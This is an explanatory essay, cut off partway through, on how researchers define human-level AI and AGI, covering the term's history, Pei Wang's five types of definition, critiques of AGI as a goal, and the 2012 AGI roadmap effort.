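# Defining human-level artificial intelligence for shared roadmaps and tests

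## What do human-level AI and a shared roadmap mean?

Human-level artificial intelligence means an AI system that matches people across the broad range of what they can do or think. The more common term today is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle many kinds of problems, including new ones. Writers often, but not always, use the two terms as synonyms. A roadmap, in technology planning, is a shared description of a starting point, a goal and the milestones between them. Researchers tried to draw one for human-level AI in the late 2000s, when few people took the goal seriously. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, the goal has since become a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. The people pursuing it define it differently, partly because of how it got its name.

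### From general AI to narrow AI

General machine intelligence was the field's first ambition. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and several colleagues wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to get machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They asked for ten men for two months, and expected significant progress on at least one of these goals in that time.

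Most of the field later turned to more modest goals. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described a major shift of emphasis from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were highly competent within one limited area. These are now usually called narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or domain that cannot transfer their skill to others without re-engineering. The classic example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to any other kind of problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

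Narrow goals are practical because everyone can tell when a team has reached them. The rules of chess determine who won, for example, but no comparable rules determine whether a machine has general intelligence. By the 1990s, the broader goal had also become slightly disreputable. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that if you talked then about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field, dates the change in attitude to the mid-2000s, when several optimistic books appeared and phrases such as "human-level AI" became less taboo, though still far from popular.

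### How the older goal got a new name

The term AGI has two independent origins. The first is a paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, in which Gubrud (1997) worried that fully automated factories and armies would set off uncontrollable arms races. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, where AI was a side topic. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can take the place of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He cared whether such a system could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle, and it did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

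*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission makes the definition sound broader than it was, because Gubrud was thinking of the work that wins wars.

The second coinage is the one that spread. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". Its provisional title was "Real AI". He knew this would annoy people, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, with Legg among them, date this to 2001.) Goertzel did not love the phrase, but he preferred it to the main rival, "strong AI", which implied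 that everyone else's systems were weak. In philosophy, "strong AI" also already meant the view that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The two sources use the same name but define it differently. Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and as able to solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. Their description doesn't mention people, whereas Gubrud's definition compares a system with human workers. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. A modest but adaptable learner might fit Goertzel and Pennachin's description but be useless to a military commander, and a machine that replaced every miner and pilot might have no self-understanding.

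### Generality and level

Part of the difference comes from two properties that the word "general" tends to blur. Generality is the range of problems a system can handle, and level is how well it handles them. Musser treats them as independent and gives two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but general, because people could give them almost any request and get some sort of attempt.

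Whether those early models counted as AGI depends on whether one cares about generality or performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. This is a reasonable claim about generality, but it doesn't show that the models were human-level, since a system may attempt everything and do most of it badly.

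Both properties also come in degrees. Goertzel concedes that "general" is an awkward word, because every real system, including a person, will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He also told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Superintelligence usually means a level at which machines would greatly surpass people in virtually all intellectual activities. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" really mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026) objects that this gives a whole field the name of one hypothetical level of performance.

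Human-level AI has to roughly match people in both generality (the range of tasks it can do) and level (how well it does them), but neither threshold is precise.

### Four things "human-level" leaves open

To test for human-level AI, we must decide which people the system has to match, on which tasks, to what standard and under what conditions. Burnell and colleagues' proposed protocol is useful here because it specifies all four, and they could easily have chosen differently on each.

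People's abilities vary widely, so the choice of comparison group matters. Adams and colleagues compared the AI of their day with both the common sense of a typical five-year-old and the abilities of an educated adult professional. Burnell and colleagues choose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They reason that real-world situations call for knowledge that people usually develop fully only as adults, often through schooling. Such a group takes the same test as the machine, and the group's scores form a human baseline to compare the machine against.

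Which tasks count is just as unsettled. Gubrud had industrial and military tasks in mind. Burnell and colleagues want tests of ten mental faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition. Other proposals start from paid jobs, or from how quickly a system learns something new. A system that writes good contracts but cannot load a dishwasher would be human-level by some of these standards and not by others.

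Then there is the standard. Burnell and colleagues describe two possible marks: scoring above the median of the human sample on all ten faculties, or reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. Even the lower mark is more demanding than it sounds, because "median on everything" does not describe the median person. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated to one another, the share of people above the median on all of them would be

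$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}.$$

Human abilities do tend to go together, which raises the share. If the scores followed a normal distribution and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one person in eleven, so most people would still fail a test of being human-level in this sense. A machine meant to stand in for anybody may need to have no weak spots, but that is a different demand from "as good as an average person".

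Conditions are the easiest of the four to overlook. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same instructions, response format and access to outside tools. They would also test the whole system, including the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. They admit that, oddly, the same model then seems to become more intelligent when someone builds it a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The effect can be large. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, reports that on one test of exploring unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Time is another condition. A system that takes six hours to book a flight can in some sense do the task, but few people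 would say it matches a travel agent.

### From a concept to a benchmark

Arguments about human-level AI often go wrong because one person is talking about an idea and another about a test score. Several steps separate the idea from the score, and they are easier to see in a more familiar case, physical fitness.

Fitness as a *concept* is the loose idea of a body that copes well with exertion. People share it without agreeing whether a weightlifter is fitter than a marathon runner. A fire brigade choosing recruits needs a *working definition*, which is one adopted for a purpose. It might choose "able to do a firefighter's physical work for a full shift". A hiking club would choose a different definition, and neither would be wrong. A working definition has to be useful to whoever adopts it and close enough to the word's ordinary meaning not to mislead others.

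To tell who is fit, the brigade still needs an *operational definition*, which states what one would observe if the quality being defined were present. For example, a fit candidate climbs ten flights of stairs in full gear within three minutes and then drags a 70-kilogram dummy for 30 metres. A *test* is the procedure that produces the observation, with a particular stairwell, a stopwatch, and a rule about second attempts. If many brigades adopt the same test, score it the same way and publish the results, it becomes a *benchmark*, and a recruit in one town can compare herself with last year's intake in another.

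Each step can go wrong independently of the others. A faulty stopwatch is a problem with the test. But if the stairs favor light people who would struggle with a heavy hose, the operational definition has missed part of what the brigade meant, and more careful timing won't fix that.

In AI, the corresponding concept is a machine as capable as a person. A working definition would be "matches the cognitive abilities of adults", and an operational one would be "scores above the median of this sample on all ten faculties". A set of memory problems the system has never seen, given under fixed rules, is a test, and it becomes a benchmark once developers run many systems on it and compare the scores. The later steps can lag well behind the earlier ones. Burnell and colleagues have written an operational definition, but they judge existing benchmarks insufficient to apply it, with large gaps in attention,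 learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

### What a roadmap contains

Engineers made technology roadmaps long before anyone attempted one for human-level AI. In *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*, a guide from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Garcia and Bray (1997) describe a roadmap as a document that lays out alternative technological "roads" to stated performance targets. Their running example is a fuel-efficient car. The planners first agree on the need, then set targets, such as 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. Next they identify the relevant technologies, such as materials and engine controls, and work out what each would have to deliver, such as how light the body must be or how fast the engine's computer must run. Finally, they compare the alternatives and recommend which to pursue. The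 order matters to Garcia and Bray because a group that starts from one possible solution, such as lightweight composites, may never consider the others.

Roadmaps elsewhere have much the same parts. *Energy Technology Roadmaps* (2014), a guide from the International Energy Agency (IEA), recommends a baseline that records the present state of the technology, a goal that is quantified where possible, and milestones with dates. It also recommends listing the gaps and barriers and the actions that might remove them. Drafting takes 6 to 18 months on average. In the IEA's view, the process is often as important as the document, since it may be the first time the parties have committed to a common course.

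The best-known success comes from the semiconductor industry. American chipmakers competed on chip design but shared an interest in manufacturing methods, which they planned together from 1992. Garcia and Bray describe a roadmap that projected the smallest features on a chip would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1 microns between 1992 and 2007, in three-year steps, with teams assigned to 11 technical areas. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*, organisations and companies from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1997, and the international version looked up to 15 years ahead. Rival firms could work from one plan because a micron is the same length in every laboratory. Human-level AI has no such unit, and any number used in place of one depends on the four choices above.

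Several kinds of user would want a roadmap for AI. Adams and colleagues had research groups in mind. They thought the task was too large for any one group, and wanted a common goal so that groups could coordinate their efforts and compare results. Companies use something similar internally. OpenAI has a five-level roadmap toward AGI. Its fourth level, according to R&D World's *Decades before OpenAI conceived of AI “innovators”*, is "Innovators", meaning AI that can aid in invention. Governments and funders would use a roadmap to decide what to fund and to see which capabilities might call for new rules. They would need each milestone to mean the same thing regardless of which company announced reaching it.

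## Does a roadmap need an agreed definition first?

When Adams and colleagues tried to draw a roadmap for human-level AI, they thought they needed an agreed definition first. They called a common goal crucial and considered the lack of a common framework the greatest impediment to progress. But they had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed target at the outset, so they adopted a provisional goal and carried on. Either agreement was less necessary than they had thought, or their roadmap lacked something it needed.

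### The argument for defining the goal first

The argument for agreeing on a definition first is that a roadmap puts milestones in order, and the order depends on the goal. Drafting a sound contract is a big step towards a machine that can do most paid jobs, while having something like sleep is no step at all. But sleep may matter more than contracts if the goal is a machine that works as the brain does. A roadmap also lets groups compare their results, which only makes sense if they are measuring progress towards the same thing. Finally, the groups need a criterion for telling when they have reached the goal, preferably one they accepted before anyone had a financial stake in the answer.

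Each of these steps has some merit, but the first two prove less than they seem to. Some capabilities are needed early whatever the goal. A system that forgets everything between sessions will do badly as an employee, as a model of a human mind and as a lifelong learner, so groups that define the goal in these three ways could all put lasting memory near the start of their roadmaps. Their disagreement affects the order of milestones only where their routes differ. Adams and colleagues suggested dealing with this by using the model of an ordinary highway map, which shows towns, rivers and several possible routes, so drivers going to different places can share it.

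Researchers can also compare results without a shared definition. Two laboratories can run the same test under the same rules and see who scored higher, even if one regards it as a test of intelligence and the other as a test of memory. Here Adams and colleagues ask only that researchers specify the system, its tasks and its environment, because otherwise a demonstration may convince everyone who sees it and still be very hard for anyone else to repeat. Without a shared definition, though, the laboratories can't say that the higher scorer is closer to human-level AI.

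The argument for agreeing on a definition first is strongest when it comes to judging whether AGI has been achieved. Temple University's online introduction, last updated in February 2026, concludes that as long as there is no consensus on how to measure AGI, announcements that somebody has achieved it are only personal opinions.

The argument shows that each group needs a *stated* goal. It shows that they need an *agreed* goal only if we also assume that they want to pursue the same one together, and that they need it *first* only if we assume that they could not correct a poor goal as they worked. Most of the dispute is about those two assumptions.

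### Wang's case for taking definitions seriously

Pei Wang, the Temple University computer scientist who wrote that introduction, has made the fullest case for settling definitions early, though he does not think research should stop until everyone agrees. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that every AI researcher already has a working definition, even those who consider the discussion a waste of time, and that it shows in their choice of goal, method and evaluation standard. The only choice is therefore whether to deliberate over the definition or adopt one by accident.

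Even a single project can fail because its team never deliberately chose a definition of AI. According to Wang, teams commonly base some design decisions on one interpretation of "AI" and others on another. If the two interpretations are incompatible, no technical fix will help. The same confusion prevents different groups from agreeing on benchmarks and milestones, and it leaves policymakers unsure what they are making policy about.

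Wang judges definitions by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950, when he needed to define probability. The first is *similarity* to the ordinary concept. A definition of intelligence fails this requirement if the average person doesn't meet it, or if it rules out all non-human intelligence in advance, because people talk sensibly about clever animals and possible aliens. A definition that counted a program for sorting lists as intelligent would be too broad.

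The second requirement is *exactness*. A definition should draw a sharp boundary or, where the property comes in degrees, give some guidance on determining the degree. Defining "intelligence" as "mind" or "thinking" fails because those words are just as vague. The third requirement, *fruitfulness*, separates a working definition from a dictionary definition. A working definition should give researchers a clear goal and help them make design decisions, above all by specifying which features of human intelligence a machine must reproduce and which it can leave out. The last requirement is *simplicity*, which Wang values mainly because a simpler concept is easier to use.

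These requirements often conflict. The Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot distinguish its conversation from a human's, gives a simple and fairly exact definition of intelligence. But it does badly on similarity, because a brilliant extraterrestrial would fail it. (Turing himself offered the test only as a sufficient condition, and accepted that a machine might think very differently from us.) Wang admits that such conflicts are common, and that researchers settle them by weighting the requirements subjectively. This matters for a roadmap because two careful researchers could apply the same four requirements to the same candidates and choose different definitions, without either making a mistake. The requirements help weed out bad definitions, but they can't be relied on to produce agreement among people who want different things.

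### Five things that researchers call AI

Wang sorts the existing definitions into five types. He describes any agent, human or machine, by three sequences: the percepts it takes in ($P$), the internal states it goes through ($S$) and the actions it performs ($A$). A human is then $H = \langle P_H, S_H, A_H \rangle$ and a computer is $C = \langle P_C, S_C, A_C \rangle$. Each type of definition requires $C$ to resemble $H$ in a different way.

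In the table, $\approx$ means "is similar to", lowercase $p$ is one percept, standing for a problem, and lowercase $a$ is one action, standing for its solution. The indices $i$ and $j$ mark particular moments. The last column follows Wang's *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which works out how to measure success under each type.

| Type | What must resemble the human | In symbols | What one would measure |
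|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The workings of the brain, along with its inputs and outputs | $P_C \approx P_H,\ S_C \approx S_H,\ A_C \approx A_H$ | Similarity to the brain |
| Behaviour | Inputs and outputs, whatever happens inside | $P_C \approx P_H,\ A_C \approx A_H$ | Indistinguishability from a person in conversation |
| Capability | The solutions to particular problems | $p^C_i \approx p^H_j,\ a^C_i \approx a^H_j$ | Performance on hard problems and benchmark datasets |
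| Function | The way a faculty such as planning turns a problem into a solution | $a^C_i = f_C(p^C_i),\ a^H_j = f_H(p^H_j),\ f_C \approx f_H$ | A checklist of desired features |
| Principle | The way a whole history of experience shapes a whole course of behaviour | $A_C = F_C(P_C),\ A_H = F_H(P_H),\ F_C \approx F_H$ | Accordance with a general principle of rationality |

The last two rows look alike but set different requirements. A function $f$ handles one problem at a time, such as turning a map and a destination into a route. A principle $F$ describes how an agent adapts to its experiences over a lifetime. A child raised in Lagos and one raised in Oslo will speak differently, know different things and behave differently, but each has adapted to what happened to them, arguably in the same way. Someone who defines intelligence by principle wants to capture that shared way of adapting, and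 accepts a machine whose knowledge and habits are nothing like ours.

Each definition in the table depends less on the details of human beings than the one above it. Wang compares this with flight, where "to fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both reasonable engineering goals, but an aeroplane meets only the first.

Each type also has its own problems. Defining intelligence by structure or behaviour ties it too closely to one species. A capability definition can keep changing the goal, because if AI means solving problems that only human minds can solve, a problem stops counting once a machine solves it. Defining intelligence by function tends to split the field into specialisms whose products are hard to combine. Many researchers doubt that something as untidy as intelligence follows a neat law, as a definition by principle assumes, and Wang concedes that most of them won't believe it until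 somebody builds a working system.

Later proposals for human-level AI fit this scheme reasonably well. Wang classifies counting the jobs a machine can do as a capability approach. A list of mental faculties like that of Burnell and colleagues is closest to function. Wang's own definition of intelligence as adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources belongs under principle.

### Could projects with different definitions share a milestone?

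Wang thinks that people who start from different types among the five will build different things. He compares the types to views of Mount Lu, which the eleventh-century Chinese poet Su Shi described as a range from one direction and a cliff from another. Each is a view of the whole mountain, so the two can't be joined like parts. Wang therefore rejects the idea that the five types are different roads to the same place. He also rejects the comparison others make to the blind men who each felt one part of an elephant, which implies that someone could later assemble the types into a whole.

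Wang's example is brain modelling. A team could accurately simulate a human brain without reproducing human behaviour, because that behaviour also depends on a human body and human experience. People often assume that the simulation would be enough. Wang concludes that the five types are separate fields of research that overlap in places and share a name for historical reasons.

Wang concludes in his 2022 paper that comparisons, shared milestones and shared benchmark problems are not meaningful across systems that researchers designed under very different understandings of intelligence. If he is right, a roadmap for the whole field is impossible, not merely hard to negotiate.

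Suppose one laboratory has simulated a large part of a human brain cell by cell, though the simulation does nothing useful. A second has a chatbot that most people take for a person. A third has a robot that knows almost nothing but can learn any new game in an afternoon. The first laboratory leads if human-level AI is defined by structure, the second if it is defined by behaviour, and the third, arguably, if it is defined by principle. More data will not settle which is ahead, because the laboratories already agree about all the data. Averaging their ranks won't settle it either, because choosing an average amounts to adding another definition.

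Still, some of Wang's own statements suggest that the conclusion is too strong. He notes in the same paper that all the schools, except perhaps structure, evaluate their systems by giving them tasks to accomplish, and he calls such tests the "greatest common factor" among them. He allows approximate comparisons between systems whose makers hold similar definitions. He even allows comparisons between very different systems on a specific application, if people treat the result as a measure of skill and not of intelligence. Temple University's introduction also says that the existing AGI roadmaps overlap, though only partially.

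Wang has shown that two projects can make the same observation but give it different significance. The fire brigade and the hiking club from the previous section could time their candidates on the same staircase. The result would nearly settle the brigade's decision, but it would be only minor evidence for the club. Similarly, a test result can appear on two roadmaps at different distances from the end. Differing definitions therefore rule out a single scale of progress for everyone, but not shared tests, data or parts of a roadmap.

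### How far do researchers disagree?

Collections of definitions suggest that people disagree too widely for this to be a minor nuisance. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 70-odd informal definitions of intelligence and believed that theirs was the largest well-referenced collection. Wang credits a later survey, in Monett and Lewis's *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2018), with identifying hundreds.

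The survey's design limits what one can infer from it. The call for participants, Lewis's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, invited people to answer anonymously or to leave a name so that their own definition could be considered for the paper. It also asked readers to pass the invitation on to anyone who might be interested. This is a good way to collect a wide range of definitions but a poor way to find out how common each one is, because the people most likely to answer already care about definitions. Agreement among the respondents may therefore not reflect agreement in the field.

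Many definitions differ only in wording, and Wang thinks a handful of perspectives covers the major ones. A roadmap only needs to distinguish definitions that would send researchers in different directions. There are surely far fewer than several hundred of these, but there is more than one.

Monett, Lewis and Kristinn Thórisson later edited a set of commentaries on Wang's article, which the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published as a special issue in 2020. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, agrees that a working definition can help focus a person's research, but objects to any suggestion that the field should converge on one. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), he defends a "big tent" in which many working definitions coexist and change as knowledge and tools improve. He adds that some good research has no direct tie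 to any definition, and worries that people use narrow definitions to dictate what counts as AI and shut others out. Stone also disagrees that policymakers need a single definition. He argues that AI is not one thing and that they should regulate particular technologies sector by sector.

Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, doubted that one sentence could adequately define the field. He argued that one-sentence definitions suit dictionaries and quick overviews, but that real understanding of a subject takes at least an encyclopedia article, a textbook or a research programme. He also distinguished forward-looking definitions of what researchers ought to work on from backward-looking definitions of what they have done. The two can diverge as a science develops. For example, physicists first conceived of atoms as indivisible and later found that they were not. Rapaport was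 not worried about fragmentation either, which he said had not seriously held back mathematics or physics.

In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin mostly like Wang's definition but describe two kinds of intelligent agent that it might leave out. A "resilient expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely meets a problem it isn't equipped for. Bees come close to this in navigation, since they use landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light and a running record of their own movements. A "fragile genius" is the opposite, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get fed and dressed. Both seem intelligent, but neither is a clear case of coping well with insufficient knowledge and resources. Crosby and Shevlin therefore want success at difficult tasks to count for more.

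Their cases show how the similarity requirement can help people test a definition. If someone finds something that a proposed definition wrongly excludes, the definition may improve. A roadmap that strictly followed Wang's definition might give no credit for building a resilient expert, even though a company that wanted a dependable accountant would value one.

In the 2022 paper, Wang again argues that the ability to solve problems is better called skill or expertise, and that intelligence is closer to the ability to acquire it. He disagrees with Stone less than it first appears, since he had already granted that no working definition of AI is the correct one and that every researcher has the right to choose. They differ over whether people with such different aims belong to one field. Stone's inclusive view works well for a conference or a university department, where people don't have to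 work toward the same goal. Wang has the stronger argument about roadmaps, because the people who share one do need a common goal.

Wang also has a fair answer to Rapaport. Mathematicians can keep number theory and geometry separate indefinitely, but a group that wants one machine with many abilities must eventually connect the parts. Wang thinks this is difficult mainly because researchers developed the parts under incompatible assumptions. Rapaport's suggestion of separate modules with a central coordinator might work, but the people building the modules would have to agree on a lot.

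### Sciences that advanced before they defined their object

The most natural objection to requiring an agreed definition first is that researchers don't need an exact definition to work on a problem. Scientists have often made great progress on things they could not define. András Kornai of the Budapest Institute of Technology made this point when Emerj asked researchers to comment on some candidate definitions for *What is artificial intelligence?* His example was gravity. Physicists have no complete explanation of it, and their measurements of its strength are accurate only to about 0.01 per cent, but he thought it would be silly to conclude that nobody can define it.

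One can go further and argue that good definitions come out of research. Instrument makers got useful, comparable readings by marking their thermometers at the temperatures of melting ice and boiling water, long before anybody had a satisfactory theory of temperature. That theory owed a good deal to the measurements. If the instrument makers had insisted on agreeing about the nature of heat first, they might have agreed on something false. On this view, a provisional goal is better than a firm one because people find it easier to give up.

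Wang accepts much of the history. He says that physics, chemistry and biology acquired their boundaries gradually, and he expects the confusion over names in AI to clear up only after one of the working definitions has led to undeniable success. This fits awkwardly with his defense of early definitions, because it means general agreement would come near the end of the research.

He replies that researchers in other sciences at least agree on which problems to study. Nobody disputes that a dropped stone falls, so physicists with rival theories of gravity can check them against the same stones. The thermometer makers could likewise use melting ice as a shared reference point. AI researchers can all observe human beings, but they don't agree on which human features matter. Also, people could correct their mistakes about gravity by observing it, but human-level AI is something they intend to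 make, and if they aim at the wrong thing, they may simply succeed in making it.

Even so, the historical objection refutes the strict version of the prerequisite, that nobody may start until everyone has agreed. A provisional definition can be enough to start with if people state it clearly enough to criticise and are willing to revise it. They don't need to accept all of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed a 2025 definition of AGI that had more than 30 authors, and explains in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* that he doesn't accept every detail and that full agreement would not be practical in so large a group. He signed because he supported the attempt to say more clearly what a mind with human flexibility and generality would be.

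Another option is to map the definitions instead of choosing one. Rosenbloom's *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (2023) lays out a cascade of definitions that produces three nested levels of intelligence, within a wider space where human and artificial intelligence occupy regions. A map like this might show two groups how their goals are related, but they would still have to pick a point on it to say which group is closer to human-level AI.

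### Would agreement on AGI do harm?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption, made by everyone discussed so far, that a shared goal would be worth having if researchers could get one. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, these sixteen researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups argue that the goal of AGI leads the field into six traps, or obstacles to choosing goals well.

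Some of the traps arise because people have not agreed on a definition. The familiar term creates an illusion of consensus, so people stop asking one another what they mean. Vague goals also encourage bad science, since almost any result can later be counted as progress towards them. "Generality" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system performs to whether its results surprise people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that most papers leave the intended meaning unspecified. They call this "generality debt", because researchers use the flexibility of their tools as a reason to put off decisions that somebody will have to make later.

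A better definition might fix those problems, but it may not fix the others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think people disagree about AGI largely because they disagree about what is worth building, and that "intelligence", like "health", involves value judgements. A committee that settled the definition on technical grounds would be settling a social question without admitting it. The people with the most computing power would have the most influence on the answer, and many of those affected would have none. Fashion and incentives can also lead a field to adopt a poor goal. For decades researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which turned out to be a bubble. If everyone had been following one roadmap, there might have been nobody working on deep learning at all.

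They recommend replacing the single general goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider circle of people. They concede that they can't rule out keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. But people usually want AGI as a goal to unify the field around one large vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the term has acquired so much cultural baggage that no definition, however careful, will stop it from adding to hype.

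This is the most serious challenge to a roadmap for the whole field, because it would apply even if the definitional problems were solved. Putting everyone on one path is a real danger, and it grows with the share of money and computing power allocated according to the roadmap. But this is a stronger argument against having only one roadmap than against having any. Specific goals also need definitions and milestones, and they suit a roadmap better than AGI does.

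Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer a weaker fallback if the community insists on a unifying goal, which is to support and benefit human beings. Few people would object to that goal, which is part of the problem, because it is less specific than most of the definitions they criticise and could not be used to put two milestones in order. They also acknowledge in a footnote that strong consensus may become crucial where people must act together, as on climate change. So whether researchers need to agree depends on whether they have a task that requires all of them.

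### Does arrival matter in practice?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) after OpenAI released o3, a model that some commentators quickly described as AGI. If AGI is so momentous, they ask, shouldn't it be obvious when someone has built it?

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because the explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded and because the bomb changed the world at once. They argue that AGI would neither be unmistakable when achieved nor have such an immediate effect. Economic effects come only after people develop products, retrain workers, reorganise companies and change laws, which took decades with electricity and computing. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore not help businesses and governments decide what to do next.

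Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why no definition will make AGI a useful milestone. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition that can be checked when a system is released must describe the system itself. Definitions by impact, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describe the state of the world. For example, whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on people, which no laboratory test of the system can reveal. Definitions by internal workings, such as true understanding, are hard to check, and machines keep passing proxy tests without having the property those tests are meant to detect. Definitions by behaviour usually end up as benchmarks, and developers then build systems that beat the benchmarks without necessarily being useful.

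The first argument here is a forecast that AI will spread slowly. Someone who expects adoption to take years instead of decades can reject it and still accept the second argument, that a system's properties don't determine its effects. The second argument seems right however fast AI spreads, and it is a good reason not to treat one threshold as the moment when everything changes.

The argument is less damaging to roadmaps than the title suggests, because a milestone can coordinate work without immediately changing the world. The chipmakers' roadmap had milestones every three years, and the economy did not suddenly change each time chip features shrank to the planned width. The milestones were still useful because equipment makers and manufacturers knew from them what to have ready, and when.

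A contract can also attach consequences to a declaration of AGI, whether or not the threshold it uses marks anything important about the machine. According to press reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to a contract that defined AGI by the profits it could generate.

Kapoor and Narayanan make one large exception. They accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train much more capable successors, and that it might have sudden effects, so they want early warning systems for it. They point out that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, since a system might count as AGI and be far from improving itself, or the reverse. This is a reason to choose different milestones, which would also need definitions.

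### Which uses of a roadmap need agreement?

For many uses, these disputes don't have to be resolved. Laboratories that want to compare systems on a test need to agree on the test and its rules, but not on what it measures. A company planning its own research needs a definition, but other groups don't have to share it. A public funder may even benefit from disagreement. If it cannot tell which goal is best, it can support groups pursuing different goals and look for capabilities, such as lasting memory, that all of them will need.

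Dividing up the work requires more agreement on definitions. If one group builds the memory and another the planner for a single machine, their definitions must be close enough for the parts to fit together, though nobody outside the project has to share them. Estimating how much work remains requires still more: a fixed endpoint and a scale for measuring progress towards it. If two forecasters have different endpoints, one may be right to say five years and the other thirty. Their only mistake would be to think they disagree about the same event.

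An agreed definition is most needed when reaching human-level AI triggers a consequence, such as a contractual payment or a legal duty. The parties must fix an operational definition in advance, because afterwards each will have a reason to prefer the reading that suits it. They do not have to agree that the definition captures what intelligence is, just as a recruit can doubt that the fire brigade's timed stair climb has much to do with fitness and still accept that she failed it.

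## What did the AGI researchers' roadmap of 2012 propose?

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* was the AGI researchers' attempt to give their field a plan like the chipmakers'. Its twelve authors borrowed a goal, used the stages of human childhood as a map, and placed seven milestones on it, including a robot that makes coffee in a stranger's house. They drew no routes between the milestones because any route would have favoured some researchers' work over others'.

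### The workshops of 2008 and 2009

The roadmap grew out of two workshops on evaluating human-level AI, which John Laird and Pat Langley organised in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and in Tempe in early 2009. Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel then held a meeting to make the roadmap at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in October 2009. Only 13 experts took part, according to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019). The organisers chose them because human-level AI was their main research subject, which should have made it easier for them to agree on a route.

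Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account by one of the participants, compares the meeting with a recent roadmap for molecular nanotechnology, which had argued that that field's original ambition was feasible. The AI researchers had a different problem because they didn't know how intelligence works, which parts of it are essential, or whether it is "a huge kludge of random techniques".

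This explains why they agreed on neither a starting point nor a target. A researcher whose robot could see and grasp but not speak started from a different place than one whose program could reason but had no senses. The target was unclear because human intelligence covers so much. Gruetzemacher and Paradice add that participants tended to argue for roadmaps that suited their own systems. Adams and colleagues eventually settled on human development from birth to adulthood, which gave them two endpoints that were not tied to anyone's research programme.

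### A borrowed goal and two lists

Adams and colleagues took their goal from Nils Nilsson, who had proposed in 2005 that human-level AI would have to be able to do most of the work people do for pay. They thought human intelligence was too varied to measure comprehensively and in fine detail, so a pragmatic, high-level goal was the best they could agree on. They also liked Nilsson's idea of how to get there, which was to build one educable system with few built-in abilities and teach it the jobs.

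Elsewhere, though, the paper describes the goal as a system that can match people across "the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities". This goal is different because people use many of their abilities without pay, and many paid jobs depend on dexterity and balance as much as on intellect. The paper does not reconcile the two goals.

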